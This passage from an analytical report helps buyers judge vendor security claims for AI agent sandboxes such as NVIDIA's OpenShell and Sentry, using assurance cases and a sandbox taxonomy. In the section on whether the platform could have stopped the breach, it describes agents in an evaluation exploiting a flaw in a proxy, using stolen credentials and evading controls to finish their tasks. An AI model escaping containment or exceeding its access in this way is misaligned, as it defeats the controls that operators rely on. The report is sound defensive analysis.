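These cases may not apply directly to an ordinary company. An AI developer runs far more agents than a finance department does, and often gives them difficult, open-ended work. The accounts-payable agent repeats a narrow task and needs access to only four hosts. The cases are more relevant to a company that lets coding agents browse the web freely and install software, since those agents have a reason and the means to contact unfamiliar systems.

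The delay before the Medicare breach became public may matter more to a buyer than the breach itself. The breach was missing from the public record for about three months, and some incidents from this autumn have probably not been made public yet either.

### Reading the record

Nobody publishes a count of the agents that ran all year without an incident, so it's impossible to calculate a rate from the known incidents. Ten serious incidents would be much more alarming among a thousand deployments than among a million.

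Survey results on agent incidents are easy to misread. In a survey, 65% of companies might say that one of their agents has acted outside its permitted scope. That figure counts companies, not agents, so it depends on how many agents each company runs. If every agent had a 1% chance of acting outside its scope in a year, independently of the others, a company with ten agents would have about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and a company with a hundred would have a 63% chance. A survey of large companies could therefore produce an alarming figure even if 99 agents in 100 stayed within scope that year. The phrase "outside its scope" could cover both a stolen customer database and an agent that opened the wrong folder, and many such surveys come from companies that sell agent security, which have a reason to choose broad wording. Surveys can also undercount incidents, because companies with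 poor monitoring may miss them and answer "no" in good faith.

Companies and security firms also disclose only some of what they find. A company that discovers a fraudulent payment may settle with its bank and tell nobody. Security firms publish findings that will attract customers, and they prefer well-known targets, so an obscure product with the same flaw as NemoClaw might never be reported.

For that reason, a long list of published flaws is not good evidence that a product is worse than its rivals. Anyone can examine OpenShell's code, and NVIDIA's prominence gives researchers an incentive to do so. A closed product with no published flaws may be better built or may have had less scrutiny. Comparing the number of flaws in two products is useful only if people have looked equally hard at both.

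The kinds of flaw and the vendor's response to them are more informative. Repeated mistakes of one kind suggest that others remain, and NVIDIA's April and August bulletins both included failures to reject dangerous input. To its credit, NVIDIA fixed the sandbox escape well before announcing it. It handled the model server less well, publishing a confusing version number and having no fix for Windows on the day the attack became public.

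Vulnerability records also leave out the incident that worries the finance department most, a fraudulent payment within the agent's authority. They list software errors in specific products that someone can repair. An agent can make such a payment without any software error, so no one would issue a bulletin, and the loss would appear only in the company's accounts.

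## How a vendor's security case is assessed

A buyer can't tell from a record of past flaws whether to believe what a vendor says about its product today. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the railways face a similar problem, because they have to argue that a system is safe before it has been used much. They set out the argument in an assurance case, and a security case is one kind of assurance case.

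### Claims, arguments and evidence

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield described a widely used structure for these cases in 1998. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports each claim. Buyers tend to skip the argument. Suppose a supplier sends 500 test payments to unapproved accounts, and the payment service rejects them all. These results support a claim about live payments only if the test service has the same settings as the live one. If a developer left the check off in the live service, the claim is false even though the evidence is genuine.

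A case can also fail because the people who write it assume its conclusion from the start. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as paperwork. In Assurance 2.0, a later version of the method by Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors are meant to search for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the claim or the argument.

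For an agent runtime, a buyer can cover most of this with seven questions:

1. What exactly does the vendor claim?
2. What can the attacker already do at the start?
3. Which version and which settings does the claim cover?
4. Which components have to work correctly?
5. What is the evidence?
6. Who produced it, and what did they stand to gain?
7. What result would show that the claim is false?

Asking the seventh question early saves time, because the other six aren't worth asking about a claim that no result could refute, such as "enterprise-grade security".

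### "Even if compromised"

At the March launch, NVIDIA claimed that an agent in OpenShell could not override policies, leak credentials or leak private data, even if compromised. This covers an attacker who controls every choice the model makes and can run code in the sandbox. NVIDIA did not limit the claim to particular settings. The three parts of the claim deserve different verdicts.

OpenShell's design supports the claim that agents cannot override policies well, because the checks run outside the agent's process. However, a sandbox escape would refute the claim, and in August NVIDIA disclosed one that affected the launch version. The claim was therefore false when NVIDIA made it, though NVIDIA may not have known. It is probably true for a current version in a microVM, but the published tests are too short to add much to the support from the design.

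An agent can also get a policy changed by proposing a new rule. In the August prototype, another AI model decided whether to accept the proposal. NVIDIA now says that model output cannot influence enforcement, which is true of the check on each request but not of the rules the check applies. A company that wants the claim to hold in full would turn off these proposals or have a person approve them within a fixed boundary.

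The claim about credentials holds for keys that the operator has registered with the gateway, as long as the version has the second check, which ties each key to its own service. It does not hold for keys that enter the sandbox another way or that a service sends back in a response. A buyer can test the claim with little effort by putting a marked fake key everywhere the company normally keeps real ones, then running a script in the sandbox that searches for the marks.

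The claim about private data is false as written because it leaves out NVIDIA's own condition that the policy must not allow the transfer. An accounts-payable agent can't work under a policy that allows no transfers of private data.

NVIDIA makes narrower claims on its current product page. It promises to distinguish reads from writes only for certain kinds of "configured" traffic, and it limits the policy prover to "modeled permissions". A buyer would be better off copying that wording into the contract and treating the March sentence as advertising.

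### Quarantine within milliseconds

At the September launch, NVIDIA said that if an agent tries to move outside its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". NVIDIA (2026) repeated the figure in a technical post in October. The attacker may control the whole server. The claim covers only machines with a BlueField-4 unit, and it depends on components including that unit, its software and the rules that define a violation.

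The number is plausible, because a network processor can drop a connection very quickly once instructed. But NVIDIA has not said whether the figure includes the time Sentry needs to recognise a violation. Some violations, such as a connection to a forbidden address, are easy to recognise. Others need judgement, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* mentions that specialised AI models can help Sentry find them. In December NVIDIA advertised separate hardware that speeds up the input processing of CrowdStrike's detection models by up to 20 times, which suggests that the speed of such models matters in practice. Hardwareluxx leaves open whether Sentry will reliably recognise harmful behaviour, and points out that the operator's rules define what counts as a violation.

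Even if the claimed response time is accurate, it may be too slow, because a payment key fits in a single network packet. Sentry keeps the key inside if it holds the first suspicious packet until it has checked it, but not if it lets the packet go and reacts five milliseconds later.

The claim is therefore a design target without published evidence. To test it, a buyer could run a script that commits twenty kinds of violation on a busy server and record on a second machine which packets arrive. The vendor would need to supply the slowest result as well as the average, and report how often Sentry quarantines an agent that has broken no rules, because customers will soon switch off even a fast quarantine if it regularly interrupts legitimate work such as payment runs.

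### Whether the platform could have stopped the breach

Justin Boitano, who runs NVIDIA's enterprise computing business, told reporters at the September launch that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, which credits the quotation to Reuters, reports that he qualified the claim with "from what we know" and with the condition that the AI developers had used the platform in their evaluations from early on. The article also reports that NVIDIA said the platform *would* have prevented the break-in, which is a much stronger claim than Boitano's.

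Several things would have to be true for the platform to have worked:

- OpenAI was running it. NVIDIA announced Sentry about two months after the breach, so in July OpenAI could have used only OpenShell, which had been public since March.
- The policy closed the route the agents took. The evaluation had one approved exit, a proxy, according to the chief executive of the software company Coder, writing in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The agents found an unknown flaw in that proxy and used it to run code there. If OpenShell had stood in front of the same proxy and allowed requests to it, those requests could have carried the attack.
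- OpenShell's own proxy had no such flaw, supposing that OpenAI had used it as a replacement. These agents were good at finding flaws in proxies, and NVIDIA's August bulletin included one in OpenShell's network rules.
- If the agents did get through, some further control recognised the traffic and cut it off. By then they were using stolen credentials, and OpenShell hides only the keys that its own operator has registered.

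The vendor's case is plausible. The launch release says that agents got around application-layer controls to finish their tasks, and OpenAI's response fits that diagnosis. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI paused work involving tool use on its most capable models while it closed gaps in its network restrictions. But the release describes the controls and lists the partners without reporting any experiment.

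NVIDIA could test Boitano's claim fairly by replaying the incident. It would rebuild the evaluation with the flawed proxy, give capable agents the same benchmark, ExploitGym, compare runs with and without OpenShell, and publish the policy it used. NVIDIA is well placed to do this because ITPro reports that it has since acquired Hugging Face, so it should have the victim's records. "Could have" is true of any control with some chance of working, so Boitano's claim remains a reasonable guess until someone runs such a test.

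### More than 100 organisations

In September NVIDIA counted over 100 organisations "working with" the platform's technologies. The phrase covers very different relationships. SpaceXAI is using the platform for its coding agents, SAP is embedding OpenShell in a product, and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase are "collaborating" on shared open-source technologies. Cloud companies are counted because their infrastructure supports the platform.

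By December NVIDIA (2026) was using stronger language, naming ten American companies that had "adopted" OpenShell, including Perplexity, ServiceNow and CrowdStrike. On the same day, Delgado (2026) wrote on NVIDIA's blog that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's desktop agent. CrowdStrike (2026) describes parts of its integration as planned, including the sensor that would watch processes and files inside the sandbox. Both descriptions can be accurate, since these companies may already use OpenShell elsewhere. But a buyer can't tell from the word "adopted" whether a company protects live customer data with OpenShell or is only testing it.

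The count is probably accurate, and it suggests that OpenShell will attract maintainers and compatible products, but it is almost no evidence that OpenShell is secure. The organisations joined for many reasons, some of them sell the platform, and a hundred companies can all use software with the same undiscovered flaw. It would be more useful to know how many agents run on OpenShell in production, on which versions, and whether their owners have agreed to report incidents.

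### NVIDIA's best answers

NVIDIA has good replies to some of this. Its enforcement code is public, so, as NVIDIA points out, anyone can audit how the proxy matches programs to addresses. Few buyers will do that themselves, but they can hire someone who will, which is impossible with a closed product. Outsiders can also use the code to check whether NVIDIA has fixed a published flaw. Publishing the code does not show that anyone has audited it, so NVIDIA would still need a dated report by a named firm on a named version.

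NVIDIA also published 18 flaws in one day and rated two of them near the top of the severity scale. It described the sandbox escape in specific terms, although a vaguer description could have helped protect its March claim.

Another reply to the complaint that NVIDIA uses safety to sell chips is that the layers are optional. Companies can deploy parts of the platform separately, and OpenShell can be extended to run on Arm and Intel processors. This also means that claims about the whole platform don't automatically apply to a given customer. For example, NVIDIA's claims about Sentry don't apply to a company that runs OpenShell on ordinary servers.

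NVIDIA has been fairly open about what OpenShell leaves out. The security company Tigera reviewed the technical documentation in mid-2026. Its *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* lists three explicit exclusions: communication between agents, communication across sandboxes, and agent identity. Tigera sells a product that fills those gaps, so it had a reason to look for them, but it describes them as a deliberate boundary. IBM's integration has since addressed part of the identity problem. A security case needs a published list of exclusions, and NVIDIA should have included this one in the launch announcement.

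### How other vendors state their limits

Anthropic's deployment guide is the most useful of its kind because it names specific ways around Claude Code's sandbox, such as domain fronting. The company's press statements are less specific. In NVIDIA's December release, an Anthropic manager says that with self-hosted Claude Managed Agents and OpenShell "even regulated industries can deploy them with confidence". NVIDIA's September launch release does describe one concrete boundary. Claude Managed Agents keep the harness that runs the agent's loop on a different server from the sandbox where the agent's commands execute. An attacker who takes over the sandbox therefore doesn't automatically control the harness.

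Microsoft publishes a list of the Windows security boundaries it will defend, such as the one between a virtual machine and its host, and agent vendors could usefully do the same. If a researcher breaks one of these boundaries, Microsoft normally treats the break as a flaw to fix in a security update. It classes other features as defence in depth and makes no such promise about them. Under Windows, OpenShell relies on Microsoft Execution Containers, which wal.sh's *Five Boundaries, Four Isolations* lists as an open-source sandbox at version 0.8.0 in September. A buyer should ask Microsoft whether it classes these containers as a security boundary or as defence in depth.

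Amazon, the largest cloud provider, uses a "shared responsibility model". Amazon is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates customers from one another, while the customer is responsible for its own data, its access rules and whatever it runs. Amazon draws a similarly clear line when it describes narrowly what a Greenlight proof covers. Under this model, the accounts-payable fraud is entirely the customer's responsibility.

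CrowdStrike offers evidence rather than a division of duties. Its paper *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents has yet escaped its intended sandbox. Someone could refute this claim, which makes it better than most vendors' claims. To assess it, a buyer would need to know the number of attempts, the models used and the time allowed. No escapes in twelve attempts would be much weaker evidence than none in twelve thousand.

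### What outside yardsticks measure

Each vendor chooses its own terms, so buyers look for third-party standards. Most of these standards assess procedures, and very few involve trying to break a sandbox.

| Yardstick | What it examines | Does it test the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, scored from documents | Which mechanisms a product uses | No |
| The taxonomy's probe program | What code inside the sandbox can do | Yes, for known routes |
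| OWASP's lists | Common threats and remedies | No |
| Government guidance | How an organisation plans and runs its agents | No |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Whether an organisation follows its security procedures | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting | Whether a manufacturer reports exploited flaws in time | No |

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agents and a sheet of remedies. The Coder executive found them useful as a checklist but noted that they don't produce a score for comparing products. A vendor that claims to "address the OWASP Top 10" may have done no more than write a paragraph about each risk.

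Government guidance can change a buyer's design more than a checklist does. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a deceived model can do. The joint guide that the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 is also advice. A vendor can follow such advice and still ship a proxy that misreads a path.

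Vendors often present SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates as proof of security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as whether staff lose their access when they leave. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over several months. ISO 27001 certifies that an organisation has a system for managing security risks, within a scope that the certificate names. Both are worth having from a company that will store payment keys, because a careless employee there could defeat the other protections. Neither tests whether an agent can escape a sandbox. The first thing to check is the scope, since a certificate for a vendor's head office may not cover the service that runs the agent.

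Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also inform affected users. These duties do not cover a flaw that a researcher finds before anyone exploits it, so they would shorten a silence like the one before NVIDIA's August bulletin only if someone had already used the flaw in an attack. A buyer who wants early warning of unexploited flaws needs a clause in the contract.

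The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy comes closest to measuring the sandbox itself. A developer announced it on a personal blog, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, after finding that people used "sandboxed" for anything from a Docker container to a read-only folder. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the agent can ignore or get around it.
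- 2 means that separate software enforces it, and an operator can change the rules.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect is not in the sandbox at all, or that hardware keeps it apart.

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how detailed the control is. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, has sensible rules against inflated scores. A planned feature scores 0, certificates don't count, and a scorer in doubt picks the lower score.

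### Scoring the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the finance department runs its agent in OpenShell in one of two ways. In the careful set-up, the agent has its own microVM, OpenShell enforces the rules on individual requests, and all four credentials stay with the gateway. In the careless set-up, the agent runs in a Docker container without limits on memory or processor time. The rules on individual requests are still in their default logging mode, and someone has put the real payment key in an environment variable to make an old tool work. These are the strength scores under the guide's rules:

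| Layer | Careful | Careless | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | 4 | 3 | Own kernel, against a shared kernel with filters |
| 2. Resource limits | 4 | 0 | Fixed share of the machine, against none |
| 3. Files | 4 | 3 | Separate disk, against Landlock rules |
| 4. Network | 2 | 2 | Proxy outside the sandbox, with rules that can change |
| 5. Credentials | 4 | 1 | Keys outside, against one key inside |
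| 6. Actions | 2 | 0 | Rules enforced, against rules only logged |
| 7. Records | 2 | 2 | Log of allowed and refused actions |

Some of these scores took judgement. The network gets a 2 because the agent reaches four hosts through the proxy, and an operator can change that list while the agent works. The microVM's lack of a network device might otherwise suggest a 4. The Coder executive also gave a 2 to the proxy that failed in OpenAI's evaluation. The 2 for records relies on NVIDIA's statements about what OpenShell logs, and a stricter scorer might give 1.

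The guide then uses the scores to determine how well the sandbox addresses each of seven threats. For example, it counts data theft as "addressed" if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The careful set-up addresses all seven, while the careless one fully addresses only two (the spread to other systems and the introduction of malicious code) and is rated "partial" on the other five. A brochure could describe both set-ups as "secured by NVIDIA OpenShell", so a buyer would learn very little from a score for the product alone.

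Now the fraudster sends the invoice from "Hartley Paper". In the careful set-up, which addresses every threat in the taxonomy, the agent pays $4,800 into the wrong account. The taxonomy includes destroying remote resources but not paying the wrong person. The control that matters most to the finance department, the payment service's list of approved accounts, would stop the fraud. Adding it probably wouldn't change the action score of 2, or the total, because under the guide a policy engine scores 2 whatever its rules cover.

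The "addressed" verdict on data theft is also generous, because it does not account for the supplier records that the agent sends to the model provider in every call.

The guide recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer, which works for isolation but not for credentials. A microVM still provides strong isolation when the container inside it is weak. But if one product keeps the payment key in a proxy and another leaves a copy in an environment variable, a thief can take the copy, so the combination should get the lowest credential score.

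The Coder executive noticed two further gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for the response when containment fails, such as an emergency stop or the replacement of stolen keys. It also scores whether logs exist but not how soon a person learns of a problem, which took three days in AISI's exercise.

The scores above and most published scores for the taxonomy's 26 products come from documentation, so the guide would label them preliminary. The finance department can improve on them with the taxonomy's free probe, a small program that checks what it can reach from inside the sandbox. The probe checks only for known weaknesses. It cannot detect logging that happens outside the sandbox, and it reports nothing about credentials if it finds none to examine.

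The framework in *AI Sandboxes* (2026) is stricter than the taxonomy. It uses ratings such as "strong" and "weak" because a number would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. It rates containment as strong only if someone has tested both the boundary and the means of intervening. The careful set-up's score of 4 for isolation in the taxonomy is based on a manual, so its containment would not yet qualify as strong.

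### Who carries the burden

Vendors generally hold that the customer must write the rules. NVIDIA told ITPro's readers that operators define which files, networks, tools and credentials an agent can use. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* also concludes that companies deploying agents have to set their own permissions. This is reasonable because NVIDIA can't know who Hartley Paper is, which accounts are genuine or whether $4,800 is a normal invoice.

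In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*, Ali Golshan of NVIDIA said OpenShell lets an organisation "draw a deterministic line" that the agent cannot reason its way around. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, welcomed the product but expected integration to become "a lot more work" rather than one click. These views are compatible, since OpenShell can enforce limits only once the customer has defined them, which takes months.

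Critics reply that many customers never change the defaults, so the vendor's choice of defaults is effectively the policy. Adversa AI's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks* examined NemoClaw in its default set-up and found that operator approval covered only network destinations and that there were no active alerts. Adversa sells security assessments, so it has an interest in finding faults, but a buyer can check both points in an hour. OpenShell is open to the same criticism because it logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA could argue that strict defaults would break so many tools that users would switch the product off. That argument is reasonable for a developer's trial but weak for a system that pays bills, so a separate strict profile for production would suit both.

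Some products give the customer no way to add security restrictions that the vendor left out, so the vendor can't defend the omission by saying that the customer must configure them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared how many of seven standard Linux restrictions several sandboxes apply by default. Microsandbox applied none and left all seven to the operator, while Daytona applied one and gave the operator no way to add five of the others. The study warns against ranking products by these counts, since a microVM needs such restrictions less than a container does.

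The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By the same principle, the vendor should test the boundary, publish the results and ship safe defaults. If a thousand customers each spend five days testing whether the same proxy misreads paths, they spend 5,000 days on work that the vendor could pay an outside firm to do once in fifty days. The customer should decide who may be paid and how much, because it can do so in an afternoon with its accountant and the vendor cannot do it at all.

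The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will address some of the critics' concerns. From December 2027 it will require products to come with a secure default configuration, and some categories, including hypervisors and container runtimes, to undergo an outside assessment. Open-source products can avoid the assessment if their makers publish the technical documentation. It is not yet clear whether an agent runtime like OpenShell belongs in one of those categories. Until December 2027, a buyer has to get the same protections by contract. For the accounts-payable agent, the contract could require the vendor to deliver the product with request rules already enforced, have an outside firm test the version and settings the company uses every year, and share the full report, including the attacks that worked.
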